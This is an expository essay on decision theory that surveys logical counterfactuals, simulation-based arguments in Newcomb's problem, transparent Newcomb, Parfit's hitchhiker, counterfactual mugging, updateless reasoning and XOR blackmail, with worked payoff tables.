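Jessica Taylor argues in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* that no theory of impossible suppositions can fully succeed, because anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then performs act X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X in that situation. The robot still feels that it could have done Y. If it could have, there should be a possible world in which A outputs Y in that situation, but there is none.

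Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it does not know what it will do, so it can consider what follows from each act. Once it knows, the question of what would follow from the other acts no longer applies. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching rule works roughly like this. Taylor sees two drawbacks. An onlooker with more computing power already knows what the robot will do, so she can't use the robot's conditionals to judge whether it chose well. A robot that becomes sure of its act too early is also vulnerable to spurious proofs again.

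She prefers the other alternative, in which the robot's code depends on its policy. If the robot had done Y, its programmers would have written different code, say B instead of A, and the robot would have seen B. The mistake was to hold the code fixed because the robot had already read it. In the Wednesday case, if you had taken both boxes, Monday's scan would have recorded a different procedure and Tuesday's program would have taken both. This view is close to Kocurek's second reading of "my decision procedure", and it has the same weakness when your twin was not copied from you.

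Taylor thinks this also makes spurious proofs harmless. In the five-and-ten problem, the program's proof that it will not take the $10 depends on its code. If the program supposes that it takes the $10, it must also suppose that it has different code, so the proof no longer applies.

Demski replies that worlds in which the robot has different code may be very different from ours. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that would go right despite all this experience. Such an odd robot might be most likely to exist in a world where going right yields 100. The real robot would then go right because doing so works well for the imagined robot, and it might never learn to go left reliably.

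Taylor answers that her opponents must imagine something even stranger, that a program that always picks the better option picks the worse one. If you choose the worse path, she says, you should naturally conclude that you are not a perfect optimiser. She accepts that her approach has a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an act as a sign of what kind of agent performed it, and she does not claim to have worked it out fully. Demski came to find the idea more plausible during their exchange but still expected it to fail in this way. His objection is stronger, because a possible world can be consistent without being a useful guide to action.

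A third approach describes the environment from the start as responding to the agent's policy. The description specifies what happens to an agent who takes one box and to an agent who takes both, so nobody has to ask how one fixed program could make both choices. Aryal and colleagues built a learning agent of this kind using infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each model a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of models without giving them probabilities. It values each policy by the worst result that any model in the set allows, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

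Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.99. The lowest expected value of one-boxing is $600,000, at an accuracy of 0.6, and the lowest for two-boxing is $11,000, at 0.99. The agent therefore takes one box without having to decide how likely each accuracy is.

When an observation rules out some branches, the agent adds their value to a running total instead of discarding them, so the policy it preferred beforehand still looks best afterwards. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better than agents using classical decision theories. They describe the work as a proof of concept for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. Newcomb's problem alone could not show an advantage over EDT, which also recommends taking one box.

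The agent also has a model of what type of environment it is in, so it does not have to discover that a predictor's program is linked to its own policy. Demski and Garrabrant had warned about this kind of shortcut. Anyone who writes down a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and its surroundings, with a gap where the agent goes. They call this division most of the work. Someone outside can then easily put a one-boxer in the gap, then a two-boxer, and compare the results. An agent inside the world finds only a large number of programs, and must work out which of them reflect its own choice before it can make that comparison.

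## Whether you might be the simulation

If you find your own program running in a predictor's laboratory, you must also ask whether you are the one in the laboratory. The Wednesday case set this question aside by assuming that you know you are the person. But Tuesday's program may have assumed the same for the same reasons, and it was mistaken. Without that assumption, for all you know it is still Tuesday and the predictor has not yet prepared the real box. Your choice would then cause the predictor to put the million in or leave it out, so even a causal agent would have a reason to take only the opaque box.

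### The argument and its premises

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), described a predictor who had played the game hundreds of times without a mistake. His solution was that a predictor this accurate must have run a copy of you, and that you might be the copy. Neal made the same argument in a 2006 paper on self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is). FQxI's *Outside the Box* lists both men among several researchers who proposed the idea independently.

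Aaronson returned to the idea in a 2013 book, where he pointed out that you could base your choice on anything you like, such as whether an old friend's name has an odd or even number of letters, so a reliable predictor would need to know almost everything about you. He called the task of predicting you "you-complete", by analogy with a term for the hardest problems in computer science. Lewis had proposed predicting your choice with a replica of you. Neal finds it strange that Lewis did not then ask how you would know that you are not the replica.

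Neal's 2026 paper contains the most detailed version of the argument. He thinks that an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 would require the predictor to simulate each participant's thoughts and also the room, because someone's choice might turn on whether an old memory comes back to her or her pencil breaks during a calculation. Given such a predictor, he relies on three further premises:

1. A faithful simulation of a person's thoughts is itself conscious. This follows from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.
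2. Neither participant can tell whether she is the real one or the simulated one.
3. The simulated participant wants the real one to get the money.

One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the participant can't be sure that the predictor has already acted. Neal replies that on that view there is no Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction.

### What each choice is worth

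Whichever participant you are, the money goes to the real one. Neal's table gives what she receives:

| Your choice | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real you will take one box | You are simulated, and the real you will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
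| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if you are real, but worse by $1,000,000 if you are simulated. With a credence of 1/2 in each, a causal agent values one-boxing above two-boxing by

(1/2) × 1,000,000 − (1/2) × 1,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy R does not appear, because your gain in each position is the same whatever the other participant does.

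An evidential agent also takes her choice as evidence about the other participant, who makes the same choice with probability R. Her two values are

- one-boxing: 1,000,000R + 500,500(1 − R)
- two-boxing: 1,000R + 500,500(1 − R)

The difference is $999,000 × R.

| Accuracy R | Causal agent's gain from one-boxing | Evidential agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 0.7 | $499,500 | $699,300 |
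| 0.99 | $499,500 | $989,010 |
| 1 | $499,500 | $999,000 |

At R = 0.5 your choice is no evidence about the other participant's, and the two theories agree. At R = 1 the evidential figure is twice the causal one. Neal explains that this is because two of you face the decision, and the causal figure includes only what one of you adds. If both take one box instead of two, the real participant gains 2 × $499,500, or $999,000. The causal agent leaves out the other participant's contribution because she does not cause it.

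The evidential agent now takes one box at any accuracy above zero, although in the ordinary problem she needed R to be above 0.5005. If you were the simulation, taking one box would cause the box to be filled, even if a simulation usually chose differently from the person it simulates.

Neither agent has to believe that a choice can affect the past. The simulated participant chooses first, the predictor then fills the box, and the real participant chooses last. Some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online essay in which a mathematics student rediscovered the argument, accused it of covertly assuming backward causation. One reply compares the agent to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People can reason about causes despite that kind of gap in their knowledge. The causal agent thinks she controls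 either the simulated choice or the real one, whereas an FDT agent counts her decision as settling both.

She also does not need an even chance of being the simulation. If s is her credence that she is, one-boxing is better when

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) > 0

which is when s is greater than 1/1001, or just under 0.1 per cent. Anyone who wants to hold on to two-boxing against such a predictor must therefore be more than 99.9 per cent sure of being the real participant, or reject the third premise.

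### Three simulations and a vote

Neal also considers a predictor who cannot measure a brain perfectly. She runs three simulations, with some randomness in each, and goes by what the majority do. He restricts himself to participants who randomise on purpose, each taking one box with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of the simulations take one box is

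q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which makes p about 0.99983. The payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get if all four always took one box. About once in 6,000 games she takes both boxes, which is worth 16.7 cents a game on average. The chance that two or more simulations do so as well costs her 8.3 cents.

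A participant who does not know which of the four she is would choose the same p. She gives a credence of 1/4 to being real and 3/4 to being one of the simulations, and a simulation's choice matters only if the other two split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from taking one box is then

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

which is zero at exactly the p that maximises the payoff. She therefore has no reason to regret the outcome of her randomising, whichever way it goes.

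Neal thinks the extra eight cents refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes the same choice, an idea he suspects lies behind some arguments for one-boxing. Such a person could only take one box in every case or both boxes in every case, and would not earn the extra money either way. He is right about that, but the example does not refute the similar idea that the participants share a policy. Four participants can follow the same policy and still act differently, and the calculation that yields the eight cents picks a single p for all of them, as an FDT agent would.

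The last formula also shows that a causal agent can do very badly here. If she is certain that the others will all take both boxes, her vote cannot change the majority, so she takes both as well, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. She also takes both if she is certain that the others will all take one box, because her vote still makes no difference. She takes one box only if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 3,000 chance that the other two simulations will split. This problem does not arise with a single simulation, because if she is the simulation, her choice decides what goes into the box.

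### Unconscious and selfish simulations

If functionalism is false, and a program can reproduce every step of your reasoning without any experience, you could argue that you are conscious and must therefore be the real participant. Neal accepts this argument, and would treat a prediction from an unconscious simulation like a prediction by category, where he recommends taking both boxes. But the program would have gone through the same argument on Tuesday, falsely claimed to be conscious, and chosen both boxes, so the real participant would find the opaque box empty. A causal agent can accept that outcome, as she does in the ordinary problem, but she needs to be very confident that functionalism is false, because even a small credence in being the program is enough to change her choice.

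The second premise is easier to defend, since the predictor has good reason to make it true. Carlsmith, who rejects the argument as a whole, points out that if a sign on the wall told each participant which one she was, the simulated one would take one box, the real one would take both, and the prediction would be wrong. One reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated you finds on opening the box. The predictor can avoid this question, as another reader suggested, by ending the program as soon as the simulated you has chosen.

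That ending creates the difficulty for the third premise, because if you are the simulation, you will never spend the money. Neal grants that someone who would not care about the real participant in that case should decide as if she were certain of being real. CDT and EDT then differ again, with CDT recommending both boxes and EDT recommending one. Carlsmith gives figures for a causal agent of this kind who is 99 per cent confident that both versions of her will take both boxes. She values one-boxing at $5,000 and two-boxing at $5,500. Both values are halved because she gives half her credence to being the simulation, in which case nothing she does is worth anything to her.

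Neal thinks it would be bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, for the simulated participant to be indifferent to what happens to the real one. The simulated participant has almost exactly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He adds that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about herself, and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future. Carlsmith sees nothing inconsistent in caring only about oneself, and notes that decision theorists do not usually criticise what people want.

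Neal's argument from the future is not conclusive. A person can care about her future selves, who will grow out of her present self, remember her day and carry out her plans. But the simulation and the real participant both grew out of the person the predictor scanned on Monday, so the real participant is not the simulation's future self in this sense and is more like its sibling.

But the causal agent needs to care only slightly about the real participant to take one box. Suppose that, as a simulation, she would value a dollar for the real participant at a fraction c of a dollar for herself. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, one-boxing is better when c × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, which means c must be greater than one thousandth. She can reject the argument on these grounds only if she is almost completely indifferent to the original,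 whose memories and plans she has always taken for her own.

### Predictors who do not simulate

The first commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that predicting someone requires a complete copy of her. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that it does, because an agent could choose randomly using any part of her mind that the predictor failed to model, which would make predictions about her unreliable.

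This argument is good when the predictor succeeds with everyone, including people who try to be unpredictable, but it is weaker for a particular participant. Someone who settled years ago on taking one box may be almost perfectly predictable from her published opinions. A predictor may also be able to prove what a simple program will do without running it, as in the case of a slow predictor facing a faster agent. In neither case would there be a simulated counterpart wondering which of the two it is.

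Physics may limit the simulations too. Neal says that in a classical world, the predictor could measure every molecule of a participant as precisely as she liked. But in quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing the original. No one knows whether thought depends on such fine details. Neal guesses that a conscious near-copy is possible in principle, but that for some people it would often choose differently from the original.

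Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest a way to make the argument without a literal simulation. Perhaps which things you might be should depend only on how they behave. A prediction that is bound to match your choice behaves as you do in the one respect that matters, so perhaps you should give some credence to being the prediction. This extends the argument to every sufficiently accurate predictor, but it also makes the argument much harder to accept, because a prediction can be a proof about a program or a note in the predictor's file. These have no thoughts, so it is hard to see what it would mean to wonder whether you are one.

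### How to count copies

When there is certainly one simulation, it seems natural to divide your credence evenly between being the simulation and being the original, but it is less clear how to divide it when there may be no simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a 75% accurate predictor who tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails, she runs a perfect simulation of you and uses its choice as her prediction.

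Two well-known rules cover such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your situation who actually exist. At least one such observer would exist whether the coin landed heads or tails, so finding yourself in front of the boxes is no evidence about the coin. You give 1/2 to heads and split the other half equally between the two participants in the tails world, so your credence that you are the simulation is 1/4. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you give extra weight to worlds with more observers in your situation, so your credence in each position is proportional to the expected number of observers in it. Each of the three positions has an expected number of 1/2, so you give 1/3 to each.

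The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember an earlier waking. Philosophers call the two sides halfers and thirders, after the credence each thinks she should give to heads.

A causal agent takes one box against the coin-tossing predictor under either rule, since 1/4 and 1/3 are both far above 1/1001. The rules recommend different choices when a simulation is unlikely. Suppose the predictor runs one with probability w, and otherwise fills the box at random. If you had to pick a policy before the game, you would pick one-boxing when w × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, or when w is above 0.1 per cent. During the game, an agent starts taking one box at these values of w:

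| How she divides her credence | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | about 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Self-indication | 0.1% | about 0.05% |

A causal agent who uses self-sampling assigns a probability of only w/2 to being the simulation, so she takes both boxes in some cases where taking one is the better policy. An evidential agent who uses self-indication takes one box in some cases where taking both is the better policy, because she gives extra weight to the world with two participants and also counts both participants' choices as following from hers. A causal agent who uses self-indication and an evidential agent who uses self-sampling both follow the best policy. For a causal agent, the same figures apply if the program certainly ran but may not have been conscious, with w as the chance that it was conscious.

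Both rules assume there is a fact about how many observers exist, and Neal doubts that there always is. If the participants were AI systems on ordinary digital computers, the predictor could copy them perfectly. Neal asks whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings contain two conscious beings or one. If they contain two, then a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors might also contain two. The answer would change the credences, though in Newcomb's problem they would still be well above 1/1001.

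### Choosing beliefs to fit the best policy

The agreement between CDT and self-indication in the table holds much more generally. Cooper and colleagues credit the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein with a 1997 proof of this for cases in which everything correlated with the agent's choice is an exact copy of her. In those cases, a policy that is best when judged in advance is always ratifiable for a causal agent who uses self-indication, which means that if she expects to follow it, no other act looks better to her.

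Cooper and colleagues ask whether this extends to predictors and twins who are not exact copies. They represent each of these by a function F from the agent's policy to the other party's policy. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, wakes twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

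F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and assign probability 6/7 to being simulated.

The first result is that this works whenever F is equivalent to a rule applied to a fixed number of sampled choices. The policies a causal agent can settle on are then exactly those from which a shift towards any act gives her expected payoff, judged in advance, a slope of zero or less. The best policy always passes this test, but other policies can pass it too. Dorothea can settle on three:

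| Her probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst. The second still passes the test because the slope is also zero at a minimum. The theorem guarantees that the right beliefs allow a causal agent to choose the best policy, but not that she will choose it. The same is true of Neal's three simulations, where taking both boxes with certainty also passes the test.

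Further results cover more kinds of dependence. If F is continuous (has no sudden jumps), one can approximate it with more and more simulations. Some sequence of policies that a causal agent could settle on in these approximations then approaches the best policy. If F also has a slope everywhere, the simulations only need to match F near the policy the agent expects to follow.

For smooth cases, the researchers define a rule that does not mention simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. If the agent shifts her policy slightly towards some act, the other party's policy moves towards some target at ρ times the rate of her shift. The rule multiplies the self-indication credence for being that party by ρ, so the agent gives more weight to being a party that responds to her more strongly. She then treats an act in the other party's position as producing the target policy.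 A causal agent who follows this rule can settle on the same policies as before.

The facts don't determine ρ, however, because a larger ρ with a nearer target describes the same movement, so infinitely many values are acceptable. In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea's credence that she is Theodora is 2/3 in the researchers' local simulation model and 5/6 under the weights they choose for the more general rule. She cooperates either way. Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, and Dorothea's beliefs do make cooperation reasonable from a causal point of view. But a credence that can be 2/3 or 5/6 depending on a free choice of description is hard to regard as her estimate of where she is. It looks more like a way of putting into her probabilities the correlation that she has to ignore under CDT.

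The last theorem limits the whole project by showing that, if F can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. A rule is reasonable, roughly, if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that cannot occur. Even Nozick's predictor produces such a jump. She leaves the opaque box empty for anyone she expects to choose at random, so the box is full for someone who is certain to take one box and empty for someone who takes one box with probability 0.999. None of the paper's constructions covers a predictor like that.

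### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith grants that a causal agent who cares about the original can take one box if the predictor simulates her, but he denies that this saves CDT. His strongest evidence against the theory is that it recommends defecting against an identical software twin when each twin wants money only for itself. Being unsure which twin you are does not change that recommendation, because whichever one you are, defecting gets *you* an extra thousand and cooperating benefits only the other. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent the same preferences in every position she might occupy. Their agent, Dorothea, wants what is good for Dorothea even when she supposes that she is inside Theodora's head, so their theorems do not apply to twins who are selfish in Carlsmith's sense.

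In Carlsmith's other examples, you know exactly which twin you are. You might be wearing a blue hat and know that your twin's is red. Or you might want to build flourishing utopias while your twin, whose values someone altered during the copying, wants to make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are closely enough correlated and cooperation is valuable enough.

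Carlsmith also reports that doubts about being a simulation play no part in his wish to take one box. He is moved instead by imagining that he plays the game many times with play money, tries every trick he can think of, and finds the box full exactly when he takes it alone. This counts against Neal's suggestion that the simulation argument removes the appeal of EDT at high accuracy, though it does not show that the argument is unsound. Carlsmith concedes that his exercise is most convincing when the predictor has a very detailed model of him, since only such a model could predict his tricks. Neal's argument applies in the same case, so they disagree less about what to do with an extremely accurate predictor than about why.

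Cooper and colleagues have an answer for the twins in different hats, though few causal decision theorists will want it. They note that even a difference in shoe colour may make a causal agent miss the best policy in a twin's dilemma, if each player gives credence only to being someone who sees what she sees. They therefore allow the agent to give credence to positions with different observations. A player who sees that her shoes are brown may then have to give some credence to being the player in black shoes.

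## Copies that saw something different

Tuesday's program faced the same choice as you, with the same information. A predictor can instead ask what you would do in a situation you may never be in. For example, she can show the program a full box and then leave yours empty. You may also learn her prediction before you choose. Your act is then no longer evidence about it, and an evidential agent loses her reason for taking one box.

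### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see into both boxes. In a laboratory adaptation, the predictor runs the program on Tuesday in a room where both boxes are full. She puts $1,000,000 in your second box if the program leaves the $1,000 behind, and nothing if it takes both boxes. Her predictions are 99 per cent accurate, whichever choice people would make. On Wednesday you walk in and see the $1,000,000.

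Taking both boxes is now worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both, as usual. So does an evidential agent, because she already knows whether the second box is full, and her choice could have been evidence only about that. The predictor can foresee this, so agents of both kinds usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

An FDT agent, by contrast, keeps the probabilities she had before she looked, and uses what she sees only to tell which of her calculations she is running. One node in her graph stands for her answer on seeing a full box, and another for her answer on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends on the first node and determines what she will see, and therefore which node controls her act.

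Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Setting the first node to each answer gives

- one-boxing on seeing a full box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q
- two-boxing on seeing a full box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the 10,010 as "$110,00".) The predictor considers only what the agent would do with a full box, so an agent who sees an empty one loses nothing by taking both, and q is 1. The values are then $990,010 for taking only the full box and $11,000 for taking both. She therefore leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million. When she evaluates taking both, she gives 99 per cent of the weight to a scenario in which the box is empty, although she can see that it is full.

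Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange and defend it in several ways. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they heard about the game in time, and it seems odd to need a binding contract to act well. An evidential agent would also pay up to $979,000 to wear a blindfold if the predictor forecasts what she does while wearing it. She would then take one box and expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she can see. An FDT agent never expects to lose by learning something. The blindfold argument counts only against EDT, however, since a causal agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold.

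### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure, but most people react to it differently. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you would. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once she has driven you to the city, should you pay?

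Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, since they are already safe and paying would cost them $1,000 and gain them nothing. If they can foresee this in the desert, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays and usually gets the lift.

| Transparent boxes | Payoff | Desert | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box, leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Reach the city and pay | −$1,000 |
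| Full box, take both | $1,001,000 | Reach the city and refuse | $0 |
| Empty box, take the $1,000 | $1,000 | Stay in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

Each payoff in the desert is $1,001,000 lower than the corresponding payoff for the boxes. Someone who would pay expects to lose $10,990, and someone who would refuse expects to lose $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as for the boxes.

Many people nevertheless think you should pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference may come from how the stories are told, since the box story draws attention to the money you leave behind and the desert story draws attention to dying. They add that refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions that vary so much with how a story is told deserve little trust.

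But the betrayal may affect more than how the case is presented. If you care about keeping promises, refusing to pay is worse for you than the table shows, so even a causal agent may have a reason to pay. To test the decision theories, you have to imagine someone who feels no gratitude and doesn't care about keeping her word. It is much less obvious that she has a reason to pay once she is in the city.

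### Paying after the coin has landed

The hitchhiker's policy of paying saves her life, but Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing.

Omega, a predictor that you know to be honest and accurate, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

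| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as its prediction matches your choice with probability above 0.505.

After tails, though, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. A causal agent refuses because she cannot change how the coin landed. An evidential agent refuses too. If she pays, she learns that Omega would have rewarded her after heads, but she already knows the coin landed tails, so this news is worth nothing to her. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes timeless decision theory's answer as apparently undefined, and reports that Yudkowsky argued for paying if Omega will keep repeating the offer.

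The idea is slightly older than Nesov's post. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics student. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god treats him according to how he would have treated the beggar. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility now, and then stick to the plan.

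### Updateless reasoning

Wei Dai proposed a general theory of this kind in 2009. An updateless agent does not use an observation to discard the possibilities that it rules out. She finds the policy that looks best given the probabilities she had before making any observations, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for what she has observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy as

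EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a rule that gives an output for every possible input, E is a possible history of the world, and U(E) is its value. M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks E is if she implements f. She finds the rule f* with the highest total before looking at any input. When she receives an input X, she returns f*(X) without recalculating. In Nesov's case, f* includes "pay if asked after tails", so she pays.

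The name is slightly misleading, because such an agent still responds to evidence. Suppose an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and she has to estimate the chance that the next ball drawn will be red. After one red ball has been removed, the best policy is to answer 4/9, as ordinary updating does. The two methods differ only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens to her after another.

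It also matters that she chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose someone copies you and puts one of you in a red room and the other in a green room. You each press a left or a right button, and you both win a prize only if you press different ones. If each of you chooses an act only for your own room, neither has a reason to prefer either button, so you may both press left. If you instead compare whole policies, you will find that "left in red, right in green" and its reverse always win. Two copies that break ties in the same way will choose the same one of these policies. Dai revised his theory to choose whole policies for this kind of reason. Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer a version of FDT that compares policies, though it makes no difference in the cases they discuss.

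### Objections to paying Omega

A commenter on Nesov's post objects that Omega rewards people for having committed before the toss but asks you to commit after it. The expected value of $4,950 is that of the earlier decision, and you now have information you lacked then. Another commenter answers that for a rational agent "What would you do?" and "What would you like to have bound yourself to do?" should be the same question. This reply states the updateless view clearly, but it gives someone who rejects the view no reason to accept it.

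A third commenter tries to make paying look ordinary with an analogy. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets are left, and one of them must win. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But you have to go on living next to Bob, and nothing suggests that he would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him. The example therefore lacks the isolation and the conditional reward that make Nesov's case hard.

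A more serious objection introduces a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p, and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying reply that you have met Omega, so you can ignore No-mega. But another commenter points out that an updateless agent cannot give this reply, because she is supposed to use the probabilities she had before she met anyone. If she thought then that the two predictors were equally likely, she should refuse, so her answer depends on a guess she made before she had any evidence about them.

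In a symmetrical version of the offer, Omega asks you for $100 after either result of the coin toss, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result. People who always pay gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and people who always refuse gain nothing. One of the commenters who devised this case offers it as a reason to care about the original.

It is a good argument against the causal agent, who keeps her $100 both times. But an evidential agent can pay here without any updateless reasoning. Her paying after heads is strong evidence that she would have paid after tails, since the two situations are alike, and this evidence is worth $10,000 to her in the actual world. In the original game, the reward exists only in a world she knows is not hers, so to pay she has to care about how things would have gone for her if the coin had landed heads.

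### When the coin is a mathematical fact

You might pay Omega because you think the other result really happened somewhere, perhaps in another branch of a quantum universe. Nesov rules out this reason by adding that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all branches. A stronger version replaces the coin with a mathematical fact you have not worked out. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because the millionth digit of pi is odd, and says it would have rewarded people who pay if the digit had been even.

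Before you work out the digit, you may reasonably think it is equally likely to be odd or even, so the policy of paying again seems worth $4,950. But if the digit is odd, it is odd in every possible world. You would then get the reward only in an impossible situation, like the ones an FDT agent has to imagine when she supposes that a fixed program gives a different output.

To pay, you have to keep using the probabilities you had before you knew the digit. It is unclear how far back you should go. Every human was once ignorant of all mathematics, but someone could build an artificial agent that knew the digit from the start. One comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* makes this point about the ordinary coin: an agent designed for a world in which the coin lands tails, and which assigns zero probability to heads, has no reason to pay. Two agents with the same knowledge and values might therefore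 choose differently only because they learned the digit at different times.

Another difficulty is that Omega may already know the result when it decides to offer the game. In the same discussion, a supporter of paying concedes that paying makes sense only if Omega made that decision without relying on advance knowledge of the result. If Omega offers the game only when it knows it will ask for money, the policy of paying loses $100 every time. With a real coin, Omega can announce the rules before the toss. A digit of pi was always fixed, so you need some other reason to believe that Omega did not look it up before choosing the game.

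### A letter about termites

In these cases, updateless reasoning recommends paying and EDT does not. They change places in XOR blackmail, the case in which a truthful letter makes an evidential agent pay for good news. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter if either the rumour is false and you will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and you will not pay. The letter explains all this, and you know she is honest.

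Once you have the letter, paying means that you have no termites and refusing means that you do. An evidential agent therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. But the termites were in the house or not before the predictor wrote to you, and your policy affects only whether you get the letter. Imagine 100 people who would pay and 100 who would refuse, with termites in a tenth of the houses:

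| | 100 people who would pay | 100 people who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | 10 people, no letter, $1,000,000 lost | 10 people, letter, $1,000,000 lost |
| No termites | 90 people, letter, $1,000 paid | 90 people, no letter, nothing lost |
| Average loss of those who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss of the whole group | $100,900 | $100,000 |

The evidential agent relies on the third row. That row looks very good for people who pay, but only because the predictor writes to them when their houses are sound and to people who don't pay when their houses are infested. Both groups have the same number of infestations, and those who pay have also given the predictor $90,000.

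Causal and FDT agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and has termites. The causal agent says she would still have had the letter and the termites and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent says she would have had the termites but no letter.

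An evidential agent who chose her policy before the letter arrived would also refuse, because at that point a policy of paying is no evidence about termites. With the figures in the table, she would spend up to $900 to bind herself to refuse. So she can avoid this mistake and still hold that acts matter as evidence, if she assesses the whole policy in advance instead of the single act after reading the letter.

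### Blackmail and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a more ordinary kind of blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish something ruinous about both of you, costing each of you $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it stops only if you pay her $1,000. She predicts you perfectly and starts it only if she expects you to pay. Causal and evidential agents would pay once the program was running, so she starts it. An FDT agent would refuse, so she doesn't.

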